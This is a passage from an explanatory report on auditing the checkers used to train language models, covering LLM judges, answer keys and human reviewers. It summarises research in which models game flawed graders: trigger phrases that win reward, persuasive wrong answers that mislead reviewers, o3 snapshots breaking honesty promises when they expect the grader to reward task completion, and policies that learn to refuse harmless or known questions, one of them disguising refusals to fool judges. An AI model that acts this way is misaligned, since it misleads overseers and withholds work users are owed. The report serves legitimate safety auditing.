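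Llama models trained with strict judges also refused to answer new questions asking what country a place is in, including 83% of those they had answered confidently and correctly before training. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42% of such questions, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. Models still stopped giving the capitals of former states when five judges decided by majority vote, because the judges rejected similar answers.

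Yue and Vance recommend checking for this before training. The developer collects answers that the untrained model gives consistently, has the judge score them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the model will probably learn to refuse questions of that kind. The developer should also count refusals by kind after training.

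### What a stricter judge costs

Llama's results on questions from the PopQA dataset, at each setting of the Qwen judge, show the trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. The two judge columns describe its verdicts on answers from before training. The other columns describe the trained model's replies to new questions.

| Judge's setting | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Model right | Model wrong | "I don't know" | Former-state capitals refused |
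|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49% | 13% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 18% | 26% | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepts about 50% | 6% | 42% | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |
| Accepts about 35% | 2% | 56% | 38% | 0.4% | 61% | 98% |

When most answers are right, a checker that accepts few answers must reject many right ones, however well it judges. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the checker accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. Llama's answers were 83% right before training and the judge accepted 37% at its strictest setting, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right answers. It rejected 56%, which is about as few as possible, but it concentrated these rejections on certain kinds of question.

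The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the default model scores 63 points per 100 questions and the strictest scores 38. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, as it would with a confidence threshold of 90%, the default model scores −81 and the strictest about +34. These models were trained with a threshold of 50%, so the figures only illustrate the trade-off, but they show why a strict judge can be the right choice when errors do serious harm.

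That calculation assumes that "I don't know" does no harm, but in an emergency, withholding a known answer may be as dangerous as giving a wrong one. Auditors of high-stakes checkers also need the true-accept rate for each kind of question, because a false-accept rate of 2% would not show that training with a judge had made a medical model refuse all questions about one class of drugs.

Answer keys can also cause needless refusals. On the NQ-open dataset, Yue and Vance's key matched answers against short reference texts and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a later audit counted as right. These false rejections occurred across all kinds of question, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything in four of six runs.

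### Rewarding agreement with the model's own answers

Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needed neither a judge nor an existing answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used the shared answer as the key. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". The model learned to give the answers it had already been giving consistently and to abstain on the other questions.

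Across six combinations of model and dataset, this scored an average of only 0.2 points out of 100 below training with the answer key, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 points worse to 0.7 better. Qwen refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama 11%, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

The method works only if a model's consistency is a good guide to its accuracy. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers were more likely right than wrong only when at least 29 of the 32 samples agreed. The usual cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the result was 3.4 points worse than with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right cut-off requires a set of questions with known answers. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, voting among its own samples will reward the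 error.

Better-informed graders still had an advantage. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 2.0 points higher on average than the model's own vote, and the Qwen judge scored 3.1 points higher when given the reference answers. At their default settings, neither taught the models to refuse the questions about capitals.

These results all come from small models giving short factual answers, with two to six runs per condition and a training penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same blind spots spread in longer answers. In their one attempt with a different refusal task, the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the attempt could not settle the question.

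## Training a model against the checker

Tests on fixed answers measure the mistakes a checker makes on answers that nobody has optimised for a high score. To find out which of those mistakes a policy will learn to exploit, an auditor has to train a policy on the checker's scores, or at least use them to select answers, and measure true accuracy throughout.

### The procedure

1. Set aside audit questions with a hidden answer key and keep them out of training.
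2. Before training, record the policy's accuracy on them, the checker's pass rate and both of its error rates.
3. Train the policy on the checker's scores, using the developers' own method and continuing for at least as long as they will.
4. At regular intervals, have the policy answer the audit questions again and repeat the measurements.
5. Run a control that starts from the same policy and uses the same method, but rewards true answers instead of the checker's verdicts.
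6. Repeat everything with several random seeds, and read a sample of the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

The control shows what the training method can achieve with a correct reward. If accuracy stays flat in the control too, the method may be too weak to teach the task, in which case the checker didn't cause the lack of progress. If the checker's pass rate rises far above accuracy only when the checker supplies the reward, training against the checker caused the gap.

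An auditor who can't afford to train can run best-of-n selection instead. It needs only a pool of answers, the checker and the key.

### A rising score and flat accuracy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the classic pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they trained a policy to score higher on a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

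In some later experiments with LLM judges, quality didn't rise even at first. When Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, the rate at which it accepted its own answers rose from 0.72 to an average of 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In each of two rounds, the model wrote and judged four answers to each of 128 questions. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

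Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by having the original model do the judging. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after the first round. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. The later answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than the errors accepted earlier, but their arithmetic was wrong.

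Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, so using a second judge does not replace checking against the answer key.

In Zhou's comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 14 percentage points but did not improve accuracy. In the control, training on true answers raised accuracy by three points and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to widen. Since accuracy rose by only three points even with a perfect reward, this recipe could teach the model little mathematics, so the rise in the pass rate is stronger evidence against the judge than the flat accuracy is.

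The result also depends on Zhou deliberately limiting the model to a final answer and a short trace, with its extended reasoning switched off, which kept accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the models were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89% of the time, the judge's pass rate was slightly below the true rate.

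The gap formula predicts smaller gaps when few answers are wrong, so a small gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable. In the run with a gap of 0.09, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. About 16% of the answers were wrong, so the judge had approved errors that made up roughly 9% of the model's output. A developer of a homework helper might accept that rate, but where one approved error does lasting harm, the 54% matters more than the gap.

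In two of Zhou's five Gemma runs, the model did not learn to exploit the judge's weakness. In the other three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Answers also grew longer in those three runs, and the share reaching the length limit rose from 14% to about 40%. The Qwen model's accepted errors had become shorter, so length alone is not a reliable warning sign.

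Using a checker to select answers, without any training, had a similar effect in Zhou's programming test. A small Qwen3 model judged programs it had written itself. It approved about 47% of single programs. When it chose one program from 16, it approved 88% of its picks, but only 29% of those picks worked. The gap between the share approved and the share that worked grew from 20 percentage points with one candidate to 59 with 16. A larger Qwen judge choosing from the same programs still had a gap of 38 points.

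### Does the judge's quality matter, or its lead over the policy?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses judges that are separate from the policy (the model being trained) and don't change during training. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings and 42 runs. Wang used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method for reasoning models. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and GRPO reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Each judge received the problem and the solution and assessed whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first.

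Averaged over its runs, no pairing improved accuracy on new questions by more than 0.04 at any point in training. In some pairings, the policy lost most of its ability. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which was right 33% of the time at the start. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Judge | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
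|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 9% | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 25% | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 30% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 2% | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 21% | 27% | 89% |
| None (true answers as reward) | 32% | – | – |

Wang's control used true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points in the control, so we can blame the judges for its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't blame the judges for failing to improve it. We can still blame them for the falls to 2% and 9%, because the control ended close to where it began.

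Accuracy on the training questions would have misled an auditor. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. During training, the policy samples its words partly at random to explore different answers. For the audit, Wang had it use the most likely word each time. In four pairings, Wang compared both methods on the same new questions and found that most of the rise came from the policy giving its usual answer more consistently. With the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points with partly random sampling but by only about 3.5, within the margin of error, when it used the most likely words. The same thing happened early in the control runs, so it isn't a sign of hacking. An auditor should keep the questions and the sampling method fixed.

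The errors that got through look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the best in the study, scored this answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Wang measured a judge's quality before training as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, the false-accept rates of better judges tended to rise less by the end of the run (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge held up better, but size did not predict this across families, as the results for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

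It's less clear what determines how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge. It might be how good the judge is, or how much better it is than the policy. The difference matters to a developer who keeps one judge for several generations of models, because the judge would get easier to fool each time the policy improves if its lead counts, but not if only its quality does.

Wang compared pairings for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, so if the lead were decisive, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The small policy took about 26 steps to push the 3B judge's false-accept rate halfway from its starting value to 100%, while the larger policy took about 90 steps to do the same to the 7B judge. A second comparison also suggested that the lead was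 not decisive.

That suggests the judge's lead over the policy isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle the question. Wang used only two policies, so a judge's lead is its own quality minus one of two fixed values. Lead and quality therefore mostly rise and fall together, and Wang could not separate their effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. Wang also cites debate-training experiments by Google DeepMind, in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy sped up the hacking, but that would be expected whether the judge's lead or its quality matters.

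### Which errors a policy finds

A checker can have many faults that no policy exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which incomplete software tests inflated the training score but didn't change accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly rewarded programs in that study didn't grow over 800 training steps. They conclude from their survey that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

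*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how training against a flawed checker affects a model by planting errors in a perfect checker. The task was arithmetic with decimals. The two models were right about 20% of the time before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects 20% or 50% of correct answers at random, or accepts that share of wrong ones | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
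| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning, because the policy first has to find a way round the rule |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

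Wrongful rejections did less damage than wrongful acceptances because a policy can learn to avoid them and still earn its reward by being right. When the checker rejected English, for example, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese. If the policy can trigger a wrongful acceptance at will, it no longer needs to be right to earn the reward. Once it always does so, every answer gets the same reward, and the policy can't learn anything more from it.

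The two keywords had such different effects because the policies learned different ways of answering along with them. The policy that learned to write "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. The policy that learned "python" wrote what looked like a program and then made up the program's output. Asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, it gave −33.054. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

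Egashira and colleagues put a number on this difference. In GRPO, the advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

They calculated each answer's advantage with true rewards, then averaged over the answers containing a given phrase. A positive average means answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others in their group. They trained policies with many three-token phrases as the trigger. Rewarding common phrases with a negative average made accuracy collapse, while rewarding common phrases with a positive average only made it stall. Rare phrases with a positive average could still spread because they appeared in correct answers, but those with a negative average usually died out before the policy could exploit them.

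The checker's initial error rate would not have predicted these results. In one comparison, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. When the researchers limited this to one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was worse, probably because the policy learned to aim consistently too high or too low.

Using the perfect checker for one training step in ten was enough to overcome most stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Its accuracy recovered in those runs, but the faulty checker ended up accepting nearly everything.

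### Predicting the first loophole

If a policy has to produce an error and get rewarded for it, an auditor can estimate both before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply them to get a pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, $p$ is the share of them that show the pattern, and $F$ is the judge's false-accept rate for that pattern. The exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples of the pattern per step. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of about 5. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7, although it would rank as the worse fault in a test of the judge alone.

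The patterns in this study were replies without any mathematics, such as a single symbol or a bare claim to be correct, rather than plausible wrong answers. The judges accepted some of these replies despite having the reference answer.

The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples that included the patterns at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-accept rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In six further runs, the researchers chose two patterns so that one had higher exposure and the other was higher on a single factor. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in all six.

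A more accurate judge could also be easier to exploit. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also made it more likely to accept some of the empty replies. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the GRPO formula helps explain. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. An empty reply that the judge wrongly accepts therefore influences training much more when the policy's genuine attempts nearly always fail. High-stakes questions aren't necessarily hard, but when they are, this effect makes exploitation more likely.

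These runs provide little evidence of how often exploitation would happen without planted examples. The original policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no pattern took hold within 300 steps in control runs without the planted examples. Exposure also covers only patterns the auditor has thought to list, so it would not have predicted Randy's pictures. It predicts only the first loophole, and in several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted even more readily.

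In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted subtler faults. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on scores from an LLM judge that followed a rubric, and added a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, which showed when the model began to exploit it. The last column of the table gives the odds that a good answer had the feature early in training, divided by the odds that a poor answer did. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

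| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio, good to poor answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
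| Following instructions | Blessings | Never | – |
| Health questions | A rigid format | Never | – |

The policy found features early if they were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, which fits the results on trigger phrases. A policy that is learning to answer well also picks up whatever tends to accompany good answers, so it will often come across any such feature that the checker overrates. The policy found self-praise late, perhaps because it was more common in poor answers, and an auditor who stopped after 300 steps would have missed it. On a test of following instructions, the self-praising model scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a bonus and 31.7 for the original model.

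The timing varied even more across studies. In Wang's mathematics experiments, the weakest judges were accepting most wrong answers after about 20 training steps. An auditor therefore needs to measure frequently early on and keep measuring until training ends.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find when exploitation began without a record of the bonus. They gave it the logs of the six exploited runs, including the questions, answers, rubrics and overall scores. By comparing early answers with later ones, the agent located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined the logs step by step, each missed three of the six runs. The test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because every run contained a real problem. Each run also contained only one planted fault.

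Most of this evidence comes from small models and a few model families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The conditions for exploitation probably apply more widely than the step counts, which depend on the model, task and training settings.

### Policies that also fool the evaluating judge

Without an answer key, developers often use a stronger judge to check the policy's progress. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this arrangement on general requests with no single correct answer. Its researchers, from Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b as the standard judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, trained policies against those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

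Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and the policies trained against them followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had described. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

Other judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored them, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

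One such policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, refused harmless requests and surrounded each refusal with text that made refusing look correct to a grader. The researchers inspected roughly 100 examples, and all of them used this strategy. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect the strategy after they rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Policies built on two other models didn't do as well, so this result isn't typical. But an auditor who relied on either gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 would have recorded a large improvement in a model that no longer did what users asked.

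A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict whether policies trained against that judge would fool gpt-oss-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first had slightly higher agreement than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to policies trained against the larger judge and was fooled by policies trained against the smaller one. Training against reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b also scored low. Perhaps the judges that imitated its reasoning also acquired its blind spots, so policies that learned to fool them learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. If so, the judge used for evaluation should have as little as possible in common with the judge used in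 training, and people still have to read the answers.

### What training does to the model's aims

Training against a checker could also change what a model is trying to do, even while its answers are right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions. The two reporters in the diamond thought experiment pose the same problem.

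The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model expected. They wrote thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on a version with the preferences swapped. If each copy leans towards what its own documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test and adjust its answers.

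Before relying on the method, the researchers tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified each time which of the three the model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Describing the task grader instead of the honesty grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late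 snapshot and about 2 in the early one.

The late snapshot already broke the promise about 87% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the documents about task completion hardly changed its behaviour, whereas the documents about honesty did. The experiment therefore suggests that the model's honesty had come to depend on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

Tests of coding style, using choices with no right answer such as single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the snapshots' choices increasingly matched the grader's preference as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the snapshots' choices changed little. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards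 the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results come from snapshots without safety training, tested mostly on coding tasks, so they don't establish how the released o3 behaves. The researchers also can't rule out that some difference between the documents favoured the grader. The study does show that when a model has learned to follow its grader, a fault in the grader can affect its behaviour without the many rewarded examples a policy otherwise needs to discover a loophole, because the model only has to infer what the grader will accept. It doesn't show that any particular checker rewards dishonesty.

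A hidden answer key won't reveal this tendency while the grader and the key agree. The model's written reasoning is a partial guide at best. In attempts designed to bring out the tendency, the two o3 snapshots openly discussed the grader 30% to 32% of the time but acted to satisfy it 39% to 42% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

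## Testing human checkers

Reward models learn from people's judgments, and people often make the final decision about whether to use an AI system's output. An auditor can test human checkers with the same measures as any other checker. But people get tired, remember questions they have seen before, and may judge an answer differently if they know it comes from the newer version of a model.

### Running the test

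The test compares a policy's answers from before and after it was trained on feedback.

1. Collect both versions' answers to the same questions and grade them against a hidden answer key.
2. Mix right and wrong answers from both versions in random order, and don't tell reviewers which version wrote which. No reviewer should see the same question twice, because the first answer would help them judge the second.
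3. Give reviewers the time, sources and tools they will have in real use.
4. Ask them to accept or reject each answer, and pay more for correct verdicts.
5. Compare the false-accept rates on the questions that both versions got wrong, then report the rate for all of each version's wrong answers.
6. Repeat the test with a policy trained on true answers instead of feedback.

The fifth step uses shared questions because training may make the policy more accurate. Its remaining errors would then tend to be on harder questions, where reviewers might miss more errors even if training had not made the answers more convincing. The rate for all wrong answers is still the right one for deciding whether to rely on the reviewers.

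The proportion of wrong answers may also matter, because reviewers who find an error in every second answer will probably stay more alert than those who find one in fifty. If errors are rare in real use, it is better to hide the test answers among ordinary work.

### How many answers to judge

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong answers before training, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. At the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size), the number of judged wrong answers needed from each version is

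$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84\times\frac{0.24+0.2475}{0.0225} \approx 170$$

Reviewers have to judge 340 answers per version, half of them right and half wrong. That takes 17 hours at three minutes per answer, or 57 hours at ten minutes. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, which could matter just as much in a high-stakes setting, would require about 2,300 wrong answers per version.

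The formula assumes the judgments are independent. If each reviewer judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between a reviewer's verdicts is $\rho$, the auditor must multiply the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 answers per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the sample size rises from 170 to about 330. This correction applies when different people judge the two versions. If every reviewer judges both, a lenient reviewer is lenient towards both, which removes much of the problem. Training may still make the answers more convincing to some reviewers than to others.

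Having several people judge the same answer adds less information than the number of judgments suggests. If three people judge each of 170 wrong answers and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.63, the 510 judgments are worth only about 226 independent ones. The extra time is usually better spent on new questions.

### More convincing after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

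The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose one of two answers and generated an argument for it. Reviewers received the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

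For the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Reviewers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The researchers didn't train either policy on ground-truth correctness labels. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments in an earlier experiment and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between reviewers and higher than the 0.49 between reviewers'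 verdicts and actual correctness.

The reviewers were 35 freelancers for QuALITY and ten students with programming experience for APPS. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial, including some who simply agreed with the model. The reviewers judged both versions' answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version each answer came from.

| | QuALITY, reward from earlier verdicts | QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | APPS |
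|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise, in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the rises in reviewers' approval of wrong answers as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. The relative rises were 50% to 62%. Approval of all answers rose by 6 to 14 points, while the answers' accuracy hardly changed.

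In the first column, reviewers did worse than chance after training. If about half of the answers were right, their 58.5% error rate means a discrimination of about −0.17, so they approved a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the same calculation gives about 0.04. Reviewers could also say they were unsure, which the researchers counted as a rejection, so the false-accept rates include only wrong answers that reviewers thought were probably or certainly right.

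Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained version's answers as the untrained version's. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes for both. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs and wrote slightly more tests. One of those programs passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained version's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the reviewer's first test. On QuALITY, the trained version gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics.

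The researchers also trained policies on true answers and had reviewers judge a subset of 160 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-accept rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. That suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the original increase in false accepts.

The estimates are imprecise because, for each task, the researchers compared false-accept rates on only about 100 questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. Treating the judgments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 32 percentage points for the rise on APPS. The APPS result also depends on just ten reviewers. Nine of them made more mistakes on the answers the model gave after training, and a test that compared each reviewer's two error rates only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

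The data on reviewers' confidence are less useful, because the payments for APPS encouraged overconfidence. A correct verdict paid \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75%, while a mistaken one paid \$1 and \$2. Declaring full confidence therefore paid more on average if a reviewer had more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. An auditor who wants to know how sure reviewers are needs a payment rule that rewards honest estimates.

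### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from faults in the training setup. When they reran the experiment's code, their trained policies chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

On QuALITY, the reward models scored the policy's arguments without seeing the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix table in the original paper shows that the reward models' inputs did not include the story, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

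The policy was missing information too. During training, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when given the full stories, so its ratings are probably fairly reliable. For most questions, then, the policy could only guess, and it could increase its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

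They repaired one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model based on Chatbot Arena. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to tell it which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose to just over 70%, from about 50% in the original experiment.

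That run changed several things at once. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the story from the reward model and again shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the missing text. But the original pattern, where the reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. It must therefore depend partly on the model or the instructions, which they did not test separately.

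They found milder faults on APPS. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, less readable programs. They did not rerun this task or repeat any of the human reviews, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had built flaws into the reward models on purpose and had never prompted the policies to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. They argued that withholding the story simulates realistic supervision, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text. They added that many developers lack the computing power for long inputs and that popular training software often shortens them.

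The reply is right that many checkers cannot verify what they reward. A reference-free judge or a hurried rater may be in much the same position as the reward model. But the reviewers in this experiment had the story and the reward model did not, so it had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier experiments cited as precedents had other help, such as opposing debaters and a tool that verified quotations.

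### What would settle the dispute

Wen and colleagues found that people approve more wrong answers after a policy has trained on a reward that cannot measure correctness. The critique by Chandna and colleagues does not contradict those human judgments. It shows that, in one setting, a policy that can find the right answer learns to be right more often when the reward can identify that answer. The original result is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect in a well-built RLHF system.

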